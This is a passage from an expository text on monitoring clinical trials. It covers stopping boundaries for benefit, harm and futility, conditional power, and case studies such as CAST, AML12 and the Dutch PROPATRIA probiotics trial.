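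If the committee does not look again until the end, the final threshold is about 1.97. If it adds a look when three quarters of the information is in, the total permitted by then is 0.0097, which leaves 0.0081 to spend at that look. The threshold there is about 2.36, and the final one rises to about 2.01.

The Pocock-like function, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), spends 62% of the budget by the halfway point, and a first look at that point would have a threshold of only 2.16. For five equally spaced looks, the O'Brien–Fleming-like function gives thresholds of 4.90, 3.35, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03, close to the original O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. The pneumonia trial would also stop at the fourth look under these thresholds. Lan and DeMets considered the earliest thresholds very conservative and suggested capping them at about 3.5.

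Members could abuse this freedom by scheduling extra looks when they see z nearing the boundary, hoping to catch a chance crossing. DeMets and Lan reviewed the research on this risk. Someone determined to exploit a spending function can double the error rate, but with the functions in common use, even the most calculated choice of look times raises it no more than accidental scheduling might. Committees must therefore fix the function in advance but can safely leave the dates open.

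### Should the stopping rule change what the data mean?

At the third look of the pneumonia trial, the result is significant under Pocock's boundary but not under O'Brien and Fleming's, although the same patients have died in both cases. Many Bayesian statisticians regard this as absurd. They start with a probability that the drug works and update it according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data. The researchers' plan for ending the trial normally plays no part in the calculation. On this view, what they would have done if the results had been different does not change what the actual results show.

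*The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) gives the example of a biologist who wants to know whether half the fruit flies in a population have white eyes. The biologist catches 12 flies, nine with white eyes and three with red. If the biologist planned to catch 12 flies, the p-value is 0.07. If the biologist planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly, it is 0.03. Only the second result is significant at the 5% level. The Bayesians Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued in 1963 that researchers need no such plan and may stop because they are tired or have run out of money.

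Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it leads to errors, reply that someone who keeps collecting data until z passes 1.96 will eventually succeed even if the drug is useless. Mayo (2025) points out in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* that Edwards and colleagues admitted this. To Mayo, a claim lacks support if nobody has seriously tried to find its flaws, and using a method that is certain to succeed is not such an attempt. Fletcher argues, without relying on p-values, that anyone who thinks stopping rules are irrelevant has to accept two experiments as equally good evidence even if one was far more likely to mislead. Fletcher does not expect this to convert committed Bayesians.

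Bayesians can answer that the certain false alarm comes from the fixed threshold of 1.96. If an analyst starts with even odds on whether a drug works and stops only when the odds reach 19 to 1 in its favour, a useless drug will get that far in at most one trial in 19, however often the analyst looks at the data. But this protection depends on the starting odds and on how large a benefit the analyst thought likely, and a sponsor and a sceptical doctor may disagree about both. The frequentist reply is stronger for a regulator, who needs to limit how often sponsors can win approval for useless drugs, whatever the sponsors believed at the outset.

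Prior beliefs still matter when a committee decides how to act on a significant result. Peto and colleagues, who recommended one of the standard frequentist boundaries, thought it was right to combine p-values with prior opinion. They wrote that if a treatment had seemed very unlikely to work, a reader who saw a p-value of 0.05 would remain almost as sceptical as before.

### Why boundaries are guidelines

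A boundary for benefit covers one outcome, and a committee has to consider several. Committees use separate thresholds for harm, and they calculate conditional power when a trial looks unlikely to succeed. Even for the main outcome, crossing the boundary may leave important questions open. When the propranolol trial crossed its boundary, the drug clearly helped over three years, but stopping meant nobody would learn whether it still helped after five. The committee discussed this at length before deciding that the results had to become public.

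Some trials explicitly require the monitoring committee to use judgment as well as a statistical threshold. *Tranexamic acid by the intramuscular or intravenous route* (2023) is the plan for a trial of a drug to prevent heavy bleeding after childbirth. The monitoring committee may reveal interim results to the trial's steering committee only if the results amount to proof beyond reasonable doubt and would substantially change what doctors prescribe. The organisers used the Haybittle–Peto threshold as a guide to what counts as such proof, but held that no purely mathematical rule could define it.

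The data are also incomplete when a committee acts on them. Pocock noted that hospital reports could arrive months late, and that patients already enrolled would keep producing results after the decision to stop. A difference that crossed the boundary might shrink once those results came in. He concluded that nobody could apply stopping rules rigorously, but that the rules should make decisions more objective.

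Statistical boundaries cannot guide a committee's decision to stop if members feel free to ignore them. According to Ellenberg, a committee should be prepared to apply the criteria it agreed to unless it has reason to question the balance of benefit and risk, such as an unexpected safety problem. Others had suggested that members could also disregard a crossed boundary if they doubted that the effect was as large as it appeared. Ellenberg replied that a committee in that position had the wrong boundary and should have asked for a stricter one at the start.

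Committee members often have good reason to doubt an early lead, because trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate the benefit. But they know this before the first patient enrols. If they would not believe a lead of 48 deaths at the third look of the pneumonia trial, they should choose O'Brien and Fleming's boundary over Pocock's, because it requires stronger evidence at early looks. If they agree to Pocock's and then override it, patients continue to receive the placebo under a standard that nobody agreed to. A run of liver failures among patients on the drug, or the discovery that a hospital had misreported its deaths, could justify an override, because no choice of boundary could have allowed for either.

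## Stopping for harm and for futility

Stopping boundaries for benefit protect future patients from a drug that only seemed to work. When a new treatment is doing worse than the placebo, the participants taking it are most at risk, so committees usually act on weaker evidence than they require for benefit.

### Why harm takes less proof

A committee that stops a trial for benefit is in effect asking doctors to change how they treat patients, so it needs results that sceptics will accept. If it stops a trial of a new drug for harm, doctors carry on as before. Stopping for harm by mistake may still deprive future patients of a drug that would have helped them. But while the committee waits for more proof of harm, people who volunteered partly to help others may be dying of the treatment.

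Often the committee can advise stopping a trial without showing that the new drug is harmful. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, describe a trial that gave enalapril, a heart drug, as a single rapid dose to people having a heart attack. Six months later, 11.0% of the enalapril patients and 10.2% of the placebo patients had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. The committee still advised stopping because the trial could no longer show a benefit, harm was possible, and few doctors would use enalapril this way unless it helped.

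Statisticians build this attitude into a trial with asymmetric boundaries, which set a lower threshold for harm than for benefit. In MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta blocker metoprolol in people with heart failure, the committee needed a z-score of 3.5 to stop early for benefit, but only −2.6 to stop for harm at first and −2.3 by the end. At any one look, a drug with no effect would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of passing the benefit threshold and a 1 in 215 chance of passing the initial harm threshold. The organisers chose these thresholds because doctors had feared that beta blockers were dangerous in heart failure. Metoprolol passed the benefit threshold halfway through the trial.

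In the invented pneumonia trial, the drug's z never reached 3.5, so the trial would have run to the end with these boundaries. If the two groups' death counts had been swapped, it would have crossed the boundary for harm by the fourth look.

### When doctors already use the treatment

The argument for stopping early is weaker if doctors already prescribe the treatment. They may dismiss a trial that stopped on a weak negative trend and keep giving their patients a treatment that a completed trial would have discredited. DeMets and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger negative trend to stop a trial when the treatment is in general use than when it is new. An AI model awaiting its first release is more like a new treatment, since nobody depends on it yet.

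The hormone trials of the Women's Health Initiative faced this problem. Ellenberg and Shaw, in *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility* (2022), report that the lack of heart benefit was clear long before the committee found enough evidence of harm to stop the trials. Millions of women were taking hormones because their doctors believed the pills protected the heart, and an early finding of little or no effect might not have changed their minds.

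The decision to continue VEST, a trial of the heart-failure drug vesnarinone, is harder to defend. In an earlier, smaller trial, 13 patients had died on a 60 mg dose and 33 on placebo, and cardiologists were enthusiastic. In VEST the trend went the other way. At one interim analysis, the chance of finding the hoped-for benefit was below 2.5%. The committee let the trial continue because the drug seemed to improve patients' quality of life, the earlier trial contradicted the trend, and the results had not crossed the boundary for harm. They crossed it just as the trial reached its planned number of deaths. By then 292 patients (22.9%) had died on the 60 mg dose and 242 (18.9%) on placebo.

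The delay gave doctors a definitive answer, but patients kept taking a drug that almost certainly would not prolong their lives. The best justification for the delay is that some people with severe heart failure would accept a higher risk of death to feel better, and they can only make that choice if somebody has measured the risk.

Negative trends can also disappear. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease, the hormone group had 80% more coronary heart disease than the placebo group after one year, but by four years the rates were almost equal. In ISIS-1, which tested the beta blocker atenolol in 16,000 people with heart attacks, early results ran against the drug with a z of about −2, but the final results showed 15% fewer deaths on atenolol. DeMets and colleagues say that reversals this large are uncommon. ISIS-1 is a warning against stopping at nominal significance,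 but it does not count against asymmetric boundaries, because a z of −2 would not have crossed even MERIT-HF's boundary for harm.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many premature heartbeats were about four times as likely to die as other survivors. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats very effectively. US regulators had approved them for serious rhythm disorders, and doctors were also giving them to survivors with few or no symptoms. Most doctors assumed that fewer premature beats would mean fewer deaths, although no trial had shown it.

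The NHLBI-sponsored Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes in detail how the committee monitored the trial. Investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and test encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients first tried the drugs during a run-in period. If a drug suppressed at least 80% of a patient's premature beats, investigators randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

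The investigators expected the drugs to help, so they planned a one-tailed test that looked only for benefit. The full 5% error rate was on that side, so a final z of 1.645 would have counted as success. Proving harm was not the trial's main aim, and the investigators doubted that any committee would let a trial run long enough to do it.

The committee first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. It asked for the usual threshold of 1.96, which reduced the trial's chance of detecting the expected benefit from 90% to about 85%. It also added a boundary for harm that mirrored the one for benefit, though the members did not expect to need it. They called this boundary advisory because they wanted to be free to act before the results crossed it, or to decline to act afterwards.

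In January 1988, before seeing any results, the members decided to look at the arms only under code names, hoping to stay objective. In September they learned that three of 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 of 571 on "Drug Y" had died suddenly. Either the drugs were preventing most sudden deaths or they were causing them. The members could have asked which arm was which, but the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected in the trial, so they stayed blind and planned to meet again in six months.

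The trial's coordinating centre also tallied the results every month. In late January 1989 it told NHLBI that the difference had grown, and on 2 March the committee learned in a conference call that Drug Y was the active treatment. The members asked the centre to check that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes and to search the clinics for deaths not yet reported. When they met on 16 and 17 April, the findings had held up, and the results had crossed the boundary for harm. Since most of the deaths were among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos, the committee examined those patients separately.

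| Results | Active drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988, all three drugs: sudden deaths first reported | 19 | 3 |
| The same date, after late reports arrived | 22 | 10 |
| April 1989, encainide and flecainide: deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 |
| April 1989, encainide and flecainide: deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 |
| Final count, encainide and flecainide: all deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 |

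The committee recommended stopping both drugs and told NHLBI the same day. The investigators heard the next day, and regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden heard immediately. The CAST Investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), published that August, estimated that patients on the two drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo. Only 15% of the sudden deaths the trial was designed to count had occurred.

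CAST supports FDA's objection to committees that do not know which arm is which. Nineteen deaths against three would be thin evidence for adopting a drug if the nineteen were on placebo, but an urgent reason to investigate it if they were on the drug, and the members did not know which was the case. If they had asked in September, they would probably have searched the clinics and met again much sooner.

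It is less clear that they should have stopped the trial in September. The first count would have crossed the advisory boundary, but the corrected count of 22 to 10 would not. DeMets and Friedman point out that the committee would have ended the trial because of an extreme result and then seen the evidence weaken. Doctors who believed in the drugs could then have kept prescribing them, whereas the April results were much harder to dismiss.

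### Conditional power

Some trials have to stop because they can no longer answer their question. Ellenberg and Shaw describe one that tested drugs to prevent blood clots in people with COVID-19 who were not in hospital. Only three of 558 participants had a clot or a related event, so there was almost nothing to prevent, and the committee advised stopping for futility.

Most cases are less obvious, and committees often use conditional power to judge them. This is the probability that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. If the final threshold is 1.96, the formula is

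conditional power = Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

Here z is the current statistic, t is the information fraction, and Φ is the bell-curve probability used in the alpha-spending function. The parameter θ is the average final z that the trial would produce if the treatment effect were as large as assumed. The existing data contribute z√t to the final z, and the remaining data should add θ(1 − t) on average. The divisor, √(1 − t), is the typical size of the chance variation still to come.

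Suppose z is 1.0 with half the information in. The existing data contribute 0.71 to the final z. If the current trend continues, θ is 1.41 and the rest of the trial should add another 0.71, for a final z of 1.41. This is 0.55 short of the threshold. The remaining chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the final result would have to be at least 0.77 standard deviations better than expected, which happens about 22% of the time.

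Now suppose the drug works as well as the sponsor hoped, and the trial had a 90% chance of detecting such an effect. Then θ is 1.96 + 1.28, or 3.24, and the second half should add 1.62. The expected final z is 2.33, above the threshold, and conditional power is about 70%.

| Assumption about the remaining data | z = 1.0, half the information in | z = 1.0, 80% of the information in |
|---|---|---|
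| The drug has no effect | 4% | 1% |
| The current trend continues | 22% | 3% |
| The originally planned effect is real | 70% | 18% |
| The effect is at the upper end of the 90% confidence interval | 81% | 14% |

According to Ellenberg and Shaw, committees commonly consider stopping when conditional power falls below 10% to 20%. At the halfway point in this example, a committee would clearly continue if it assumed the planned effect, be close to stopping if it assumed the current trend, and stop if it assumed no effect. The current trend is unreliable because it rests on only half the data. The planned effect reflects hopes from before the trial, and a committee that always relies on it will give too little weight to disappointing results. If the planned effect were real, a z of 1.0 or lower at halfway would occur only about 10% of the time, so the data already give some reason to doubt it.

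Ellenberg and Shaw suggest that committees calculate conditional power under several assumptions. In their hypothetical trial, investigators hoped a new drug would raise survival from 25% to 50%. A quarter of the way through, five of 20 patients had survived on the old drug and four of 19 on the new one. Conditional power was 63% under the planned effect and below 1% if the trend continued. If a similar pattern had appeared halfway through, conditional power under the planned effect would have been only 17%.

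Committees also use information from outside the trial. CIRT tested whether the anti-inflammatory drug methotrexate prevents heart attacks and strokes. Conditional power under the planned effect was still 28%, but the committee advised stopping because trials of similar drugs had found much smaller effects than CIRT had planned for and methotrexate was not reducing the signs of inflammation in patients' blood.

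### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule defines when a trial should stop because success has become unlikely. Suppose the trial in the worked example will stop at halfway if z is below 1.0, and will otherwise continue to a final test at 1.96. Some trials of useless drugs that would have passed the final test through late luck now end at halfway, so the chance of wrongly concluding that a useless drug is better falls from 2.5% to about 2.0%.

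The sponsor can then lower the final threshold to about 1.85, which brings the error rate back up to 2.5%. This makes the futility rule binding, because the 2.5% figure assumes that the committee always obeys it. If the committee always ignored it, the error rate would be about 3.2%. With a non-binding rule, the final threshold stays at 1.96, and the committee can override the rule and continue the trial without raising the error rate above 2.5%.

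FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline written with regulators and companies from other countries, generally recommends non-binding rules because a decision about futility may depend on safety data and on outcomes other than the main one. Statisticians at Cambridge's MRC Biostatistics Unit asked for a clearer explanation of this preference throughout the document. The case for non-binding rules is strong, at least for futility, because a binding rule makes the final test slightly easier for the sponsor but takes away the committee's discretion.

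Both kinds of rule cause trials to miss some effective drugs. In the example, with the final threshold at 1.96, the chance of detecting the planned effect drops from 90% to about 85%. Mistakes in the interim data can make this more likely. LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, stopped for futility when conditional power was about 10%, but its final analysis showed a significant benefit. The interim analysis had used the investigators' judgments of whether each cancer had progressed, and a central panel later disagreed with many of them. The final analysis also included further follow-up.

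### Harms that nobody specified in advance

Suppose that by the third look of the pneumonia trial, eight patients on the drug had died of liver failure, and none on placebo. The drug would still be ahead on total deaths, with 200 against 240 on placebo and a z of 2.1. A committee that watched only the boundary for deaths would have no reason to worry. But if the drug did not damage the liver, the chance of all eight liver deaths falling in the drug arm would be only 1 in 256.

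Even when an unexpected harm shows up in total deaths, a strict boundary can delay its recognition. The drug company Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and planned to test it in 15,000 patients. In December 2006, Pfizer stopped the trial on its monitoring committee's advice, after 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with a statin and 51 among those taking only the statin. With arms of equal size, those counts give a z of about 2.7. That z would have crossed MERIT-HF's boundary for harm, but a committee waiting for a z of 3 would have let the trial continue.

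In *Early termination of drug trials*, Jensen and Hampton (2007) defended the committee for waiting until it was reasonably sure of the harm. They argued that the potential benefit was large and that nothing had suggested drugs of this type were dangerous. The first point is fair, but the second could excuse delay in almost any case of unexpected harm. CAST's pilot study, for example, had not pointed to major toxicity either.

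Some committees have stopped treatment without a stopping boundary to justify it. In CARET, which gave beta carotene and retinol to smokers and asbestos workers to prevent lung cancer, the death rate was 17% higher on the supplements. The results did not meet the trial's criteria for stopping, but a Finnish trial had found the same pattern with beta carotene, and the committee ended treatment 21 months early. In a trial of the circulation drug ketanserin, among patients who also took potassium-lowering diuretics, 35 died on ketanserin and 15 on placebo. The committee stopped the trial only for patients taking those diuretics.

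The moricizine part of CAST continued as CAST-II, which revealed a harm that the original design could not detect. Every patient had taken an active drug during the first trial's run-in, so nobody could tell whether the number of deaths in that period was unusually high. In CAST-II, some patients took a placebo during a two-week run-in. By April 1991, 12 patients had died suddenly on moricizine during the run-in and three on placebo. The results had not crossed the advisory boundary, and the committee decided to wait three months. By July the count was 15 to three, conditional power for the main trial had fallen below 10%, and the committee advised stopping.

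Committees cannot stop for every worrying difference, because they look at so many outcomes. If a committee checks 20 unrelated side effects of a harmless drug, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for harm, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. In AIM-HIGH, a trial of niacin, the committee saw an unexpected excess of strokes on the drug. The medical news site MDedge reported that, after careful review, the count was 27 strokes on niacin and 15 on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the trial's doctors called it "a play of chance". The trial had crossed its futility boundary regardless of the strokes.

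A partial remedy is to set a lower threshold as a flag. When an outcome crosses it, the committee has to check the data, look at related outcomes and meet again soon, but does not have to stop the trial. In September 1988, a flag at a z of 2 in either direction would have led the CAST committee to search the clinics for unreported deaths, even without knowing which drug was which. The committee did not ask for that search until the following March.

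## Decisions that turned out wrong

In hindsight, the CAST committee should have asked sooner which patients were taking the drugs. But like every committee, it had to decide without knowing how the trial would end. A critic who calls such a decision wrong therefore has to say what the committee could have been expected to get right at the time.

### What makes a stopping decision wrong

Some critics judge a decision by its outcome, so they call it a mistake to stop a trial for benefit if the drug later proves useless. Others ask whether the committee reasoned well from the data it had, or whether patients would have fared better under the opposite decision. The same decision can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. A careless committee may get a good outcome by luck, and a careful one will sometimes get a bad outcome, because even a sound boundary for benefit lets through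 up to 2.5% of useless drugs.

Stanev (2016), in *Quantitative Framework for Retrospective Assessment of Interim Decisions in Clinical Trials*, argued that a good outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision. Stanev instead judged a decision by whether the committee had a principled reason that it could state in public. To assess this, an analyst reconstructs the decision: the options, the possible truths about the treatment, the consequences of each option, the stopping rule and the losses that the committee wanted to avoid. The analyst then changes one element at a time and checks whether a different choice would have been better.

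Stanev invents a trial for a population of 100 people with HIV. Twenty enter the trial, ten on each treatment, and the committee reviews the results once, when half have been treated. Half of patients do well on the standard treatment, and either half or 70% do well on the new one. Everyone outside the trial then receives whichever treatment the committee chooses.

| Decision | Loss if the treatments are equal | Loss if the new treatment is better |
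|---|---|---|
| Stop halfway, adopt the new treatment | 0.95 | 1 |
| Stop halfway, keep the standard one | 0 | 19 |
| Finish, adopt the new treatment | 0.90 | 2 |
| Finish, keep the standard one | 0 | 18 |

The 19 is the number of recoveries lost when five people in the trial and 90 outside it get the worse treatment, and each loses a 20% chance of doing well. The small losses in the middle column come from a penalty of 0.01 for each patient who takes a new treatment that is no better than the old one.

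With these losses, a Bayesian stopping rule did better on average than one resembling O'Brien and Fleming's, unless the new treatment's benefit was small. Stanev then switched to "scientific" losses, which penalise every wrong conclusion equally, however many patients it affects. The ranking reversed, except when the benefit was very large. Two committee members could therefore agree about the data but disagree about stopping because they care about different losses.

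Stanev calls a decision permissible if it is the best choice by at least one criterion. This standard is easy to meet, because an inventive analyst can find a criterion to suit almost any decision. Stanev's framework is more demanding when it assesses the rule separately from the decision made under it, since a committee can faithfully apply a rule it should never have accepted. Outsiders can seldom make either assessment properly, because committees rarely publish their reasons.

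### What a stopped trial cannot show

When a trial stops early, researchers rarely learn what it would have found. If it stopped because one treatment looked better, doctors usually offer that treatment to everybody, and the comparison ends. Researchers learn the full result when a trial continues, so the best-known cases of committees being proved right are those where they refused to stop. Peter Kleist, a specialist in pharmaceutical medicine, described one in Applied Clinical Trials. After 722 patients with severe sepsis had entered a trial of the drug tifacogin, survival was ten percentage points higher on the drug than on placebo. The committee let the trial continue, and among all 1,754 patients the drug had no effect on deaths.

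Nobody can make a matching list of early stops that more data would have confirmed. A release check that blocked an AI model would leave a similar gap, because nobody would see what the model would have done after release.

Researchers have tried to judge whether stopping a trial was a mistake by comparing stopped trials with completed trials of the same treatment, and by simulating trials in which they know the true effect. Occasionally, they can also use data that arrive after the decision to stop.

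### Stopping too soon for benefit

Results fluctuate as a trial proceeds, and a committee is most likely to stop for benefit when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. This effect is strongest when the trial has recorded few events (deaths or the other outcomes it counts). In *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit* (2005), Pocock calculated how large a benefit a typical trial stopped early for this reason would have to show. A review of 143 such trials had found a median of 66 events. To reach a p-value of 0.001 with 66 events, a trial needs about 46 in the control group and 20 in the treatment group, an apparent 57% reduction in risk that few treatments achieve. Pocock concluded that most trials stopped early for benefit should not have stopped when they did.

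STOPIT-2, the second Study of Trial Policy of Interim Truncation, measured how much trials that are stopped early (truncated) exaggerate a treatment's benefit. Briel, Lane and colleagues (2009) set out the method in advance in *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*. For each truncated trial, the researchers looked for systematic reviews on the same question and took the individual trials from them. Two reviewers independently judged how closely each of these trials matched the truncated one in its patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. Other team members had blacked out the results so that the reviewers could not pick trials to suit a conclusion.

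In JAMA in 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 truncated trials, which had been stopped early, with 424 completed trials on 63 questions. They divided the relative risk (the risk on the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the truncated trials by the relative risk in the completed ones. A ratio below 1 means that the truncated trials showed a larger benefit. The ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If completed trials of a drug showed a 20% reduction in risk, a truncated trial with the average exaggeration would show a reduction of about 43%.

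*Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* (Prutsky, Domecq and colleagues, 2013) reports that the exaggeration occurred whether or not the truncated trials had used a statistical stopping rule. It also reports that on almost two thirds of the questions, the completed trials taken together failed to demonstrate a benefit. This does not show that there was no benefit, because some of those trials may have been too small to detect one.

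The comparison covers only questions on which somebody ran other trials, a weakness that better matching could not remove. Prutsky and colleagues warned that a trial stopped early can discourage further research, and this seems most likely when its results are overwhelming. The most convincing early stops may therefore be missing from the comparison.

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, avoided this problem by simulating a million trials. They modelled them on a trial of the blood thinner warfarin with 508 patients and about two years of follow-up. Eight doctors and pharmacists estimated how well new drugs usually work. They expected half to do nothing, 39% to reduce risk by about 15%, 6% to do considerably better and 5% to cause harm. The simulated trials had one interim look and stopped if z exceeded 2.782. The authors also simulated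 the same trials without an interim look, and much larger trials based on SPRINT, a study of blood-pressure targets. These are the median results among trials that found a significant benefit:

| | Typical trial, stopped early | Typical trial, completed | Large trial, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 72 | 194 | 588 |
| Observed reduction in risk | 54.8% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| True reduction in risk | 38.6% | 27.0% | 26.0% |
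| Exaggeration, in percentage points | 14.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Share in which the drug was actually harmful | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

In the typical trial that stopped early, the true benefit was roughly two thirds of the observed one. The medians imply a ratio of relative risks of about 0.74, close to the 0.71 in STOPIT-2, so luck at the moment of stopping could account for most of what STOPIT-2 found. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 hardly changed the exaggeration, and at 4 it was still 11 percentage points. The number of events mattered far more, and trials needed about 250 to keep the exaggeration below five points, whether or not they stopped early.

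Committees very rarely stopped a simulated trial for benefit when the drug was harmful. That is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but a doctor also needs to know its size. A drug that causes bleeding may be worth taking if it halves the risk of a stroke, but not if it lowers that risk by only a tenth. The simulation's results also depend on the experts' expectations. When Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer drugs work, the exaggeration in typical truncated trials rose to 24 points.

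### Is the exaggeration a reason to continue?

Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, who all work on trial statistics, replied to STOPIT-2 in a 2010 letter to JAMA. They argued that the bias is small and that continuing a trial has an ethical downside.

The first claim depends partly on which trials are used for comparison. Suppose that ten trials test a drug that reduces deaths by 20%. The luckiest two stop early and report a 40% reduction, while the other eight report slightly under 20% on average. Comparing the two with the eight overstates the exaggeration, and leaving the two out of a summary of the evidence slightly understates the drug's benefit. Briel and colleagues knew of this objection and planned a second analysis that included the truncated trials in the comparison group. They kept the completed trials as their main comparison partly because truncated trials can dominate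 a summary. In earlier work, they had found that truncated trials supplied more than 40% of the weight in over a third of the summaries that included them.

Liu and Garrison's figures support the reply for large trials, where the exaggeration was only 2.3 points, but not for trials with 70 events. The invented pneumonia trial was large enough to avoid much exaggeration. It had 432 deaths by the third look, when the apparent reduction in deaths was 20%, compared with 19.5% at the end.

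The harm to patients from continuing a trial also varies. In CHARM, which tested candesartan in 7,599 people with heart failure, 260 people had died on candesartan and 339 on placebo by the fourth interim analysis. This 24% reduction crossed the stopping boundary, but the committee voted to continue. By the end there were 886 deaths on candesartan and 945 on placebo, a reduction of only 9%. After the fourth analysis, 626 patients died on candesartan and 606 on placebo, so the placebo group lost little by the delay. The longer trial also established that candesartan reduced hospital admissions for heart failure.

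In October 2003 the monitoring committee of ASCOT, a trial in people with high blood pressure, suggested that the comparison of two drugs, amlodipine and atenolol, might have to end early because more patients were dying on atenolol. The investigators continued, thinking that the difference might even out. It did not, and the trial stopped after another review of the data in December 2004. One investigator who had favoured continuing later doubted that anyone could have defended in court a decision to run the trial for a further two years.

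In both trials the members had to guess whether a difference would last. Requiring a minimum number of events before stopping would make that guess more reliable, and it is easier to justify to patients than a general reluctance to stop.

### A halt rightly resisted: AML12

The British Medical Research Council's AML12 trial compared treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. One part tested five courses of chemotherapy against four. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) reports that the committee reviewed the results twice in 1998. The hazard ratio in the table compares death rates over time. A ratio of 0.47 means patients on five courses were dying at 47% of the rate of those on four.

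| Analysis | Patients | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 1998 | 340 | 0.47 (0.29–0.77) | 0.003 |
| Second review, 1998 | 480 | 0.55 (0.38–0.80) | 0.002 |
| Results published in 2003 | 1,078 | 1.09 (0.87–1.37) | 0.4 |

The committee's members thought it medically implausible that a fifth course would roughly halve deaths, so they did not recommend closing the comparison. They were right to doubt the benefit, which later disappeared. *Attempts to optimize induction and consolidation treatment in acute myeloid leukemia* (Burnett, Hills and colleagues), the full report on the trial, concluded that four courses were enough and that a fifth might harm older patients. *Defining the Optimal Total Number of Chemotherapy Courses in Younger Patients* notes that a successor trial, AML15, also found no benefit from a fifth course.

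Wheatley and Clayton looked for a clinical explanation, such as a change in the kind of patients who enrolled, and found none. They considered chance the most likely cause. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, about 65 patients had died by the first review, 110 by the second and 300 by the end. For the ratio to finish at 1.09, patients on five courses must have died about 1.6 times as fast as the others after the second review. A reversal that large would be very rare in a trial chosen at random, but statisticians wrote about AML12 because it was so unusual.

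Even allowing for the committee's scepticism, the fifth course was unlikely to be useless. Suppose a doctor had been 95% sure beforehand that the true hazard ratio lay between 0.70 and 1.43. Combining that opinion with the data from the second review gives a best estimate of about 0.75, and a probability of over 98% that the fifth course helped at least a little. The members were therefore lucky that the benefit vanished altogether. A better justification for continuing the trial is that chemotherapy is toxic, so doctors needed to know how large the benefit was before giving everyone another course.

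The case does not fully support Wheatley and Clayton's lesson that committees should not use fixed stopping rules based on a p-value. At the second review, after 110 of an eventual 300 deaths, the z-statistic was about 3.1. The O'Brien–Fleming-like spending function sets a threshold of about 3.5 at that point, so a committee following it would have continued the trial without overriding its rule. The result would have crossed a Haybittle–Peto threshold of 3, and a committee using that rule would have had to judge whether to override it.

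### Harm seen late: PROPATRIA

Dutch doctors began the PROPATRIA trial hoping that probiotics, or beneficial bacteria, would prevent infections in people with severe inflammation of the pancreas. Fifteen hospitals gave the bacteria through a tube into the small intestine. The researchers and the ethics board classed the product as a food. According to CCMO, the Dutch authority that oversees research on people, the researchers announced on 23 January 2008, just after the trial ended, that more patients had died on probiotics than on placebo.

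| | Probiotics | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 152 | 144 |
| Deaths | 24 (16%) | 9 (6%) |

The probiotics had not prevented infections, which were about equally common in the two groups. *Probiotic prophylaxis in predicted severe acute pancreatitis* (Besselink et al., 2008) concluded that doctors should not give probiotics to such patients.

The monitoring committee had examined the results after 184 patients and recommended completing the trial. Its members did not know which group was which. Under their rule, the trial would stop for benefit if the p-value for infections was below 0.0081, and for futility if it was above 0.382. The p-value was meant to be one-sided, testing only for fewer infections on probiotics.

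The mathematician Richard Gill worked out what had probably gone wrong from figures the researchers had accidentally given to journalists. Gill (2008) explains in *Statistics, ethics, and probiotica* that infections were about five percentage points more common in the probiotics group at the interim analysis. The statistical software calculated the one-sided p-value in whichever direction the data pointed, which here was towards harm.

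| Question tested | p-value | What the rule implied |
|---|---|---|
| Do probiotics prevent infections? | 0.87 | Stop for futility |
| Do probiotics cause infections? | 0.21 | Continue |

The committee used a p-value of 0.21. Gill wrote that, in effect, the trial continued because it still had a good chance of showing that probiotics were harmful. The members needed the p-value for both possible identities of the groups, and the software gave them the same number each time. A statistician would have seen at once that this was impossible, because if the p-value is 0.21 in one direction, it must be at least 0.79 in the other.

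The difference in deaths should also have prompted more questions. Its p-value was 0.10, and the committee attributed it to an unlucky randomisation that had placed sicker patients in one group, because more patients in that group had needed intensive care early on. But the p-value for the difference in intensive care was 0.15, so the evidence for the explanation was weaker than the evidence for the difference it was supposed to explain. Members who expected probiotics to help may also have assumed that the extra deaths were in the placebo group.

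Three Dutch authorities, IGZ, CCMO and VWA, investigated the trial. Their report, *Onderzoek naar de PROPATRIA-studie* (2009), confirmed that the committee had not interpreted the interim tests as the trial's plan required. It left the dispute over the choice of tests to scientists, but said the committee should have known which group was which. It also found that the plan had never clearly set out the committee's tasks, procedures and decision rules. The ethics board had approved the plan without objecting to this.

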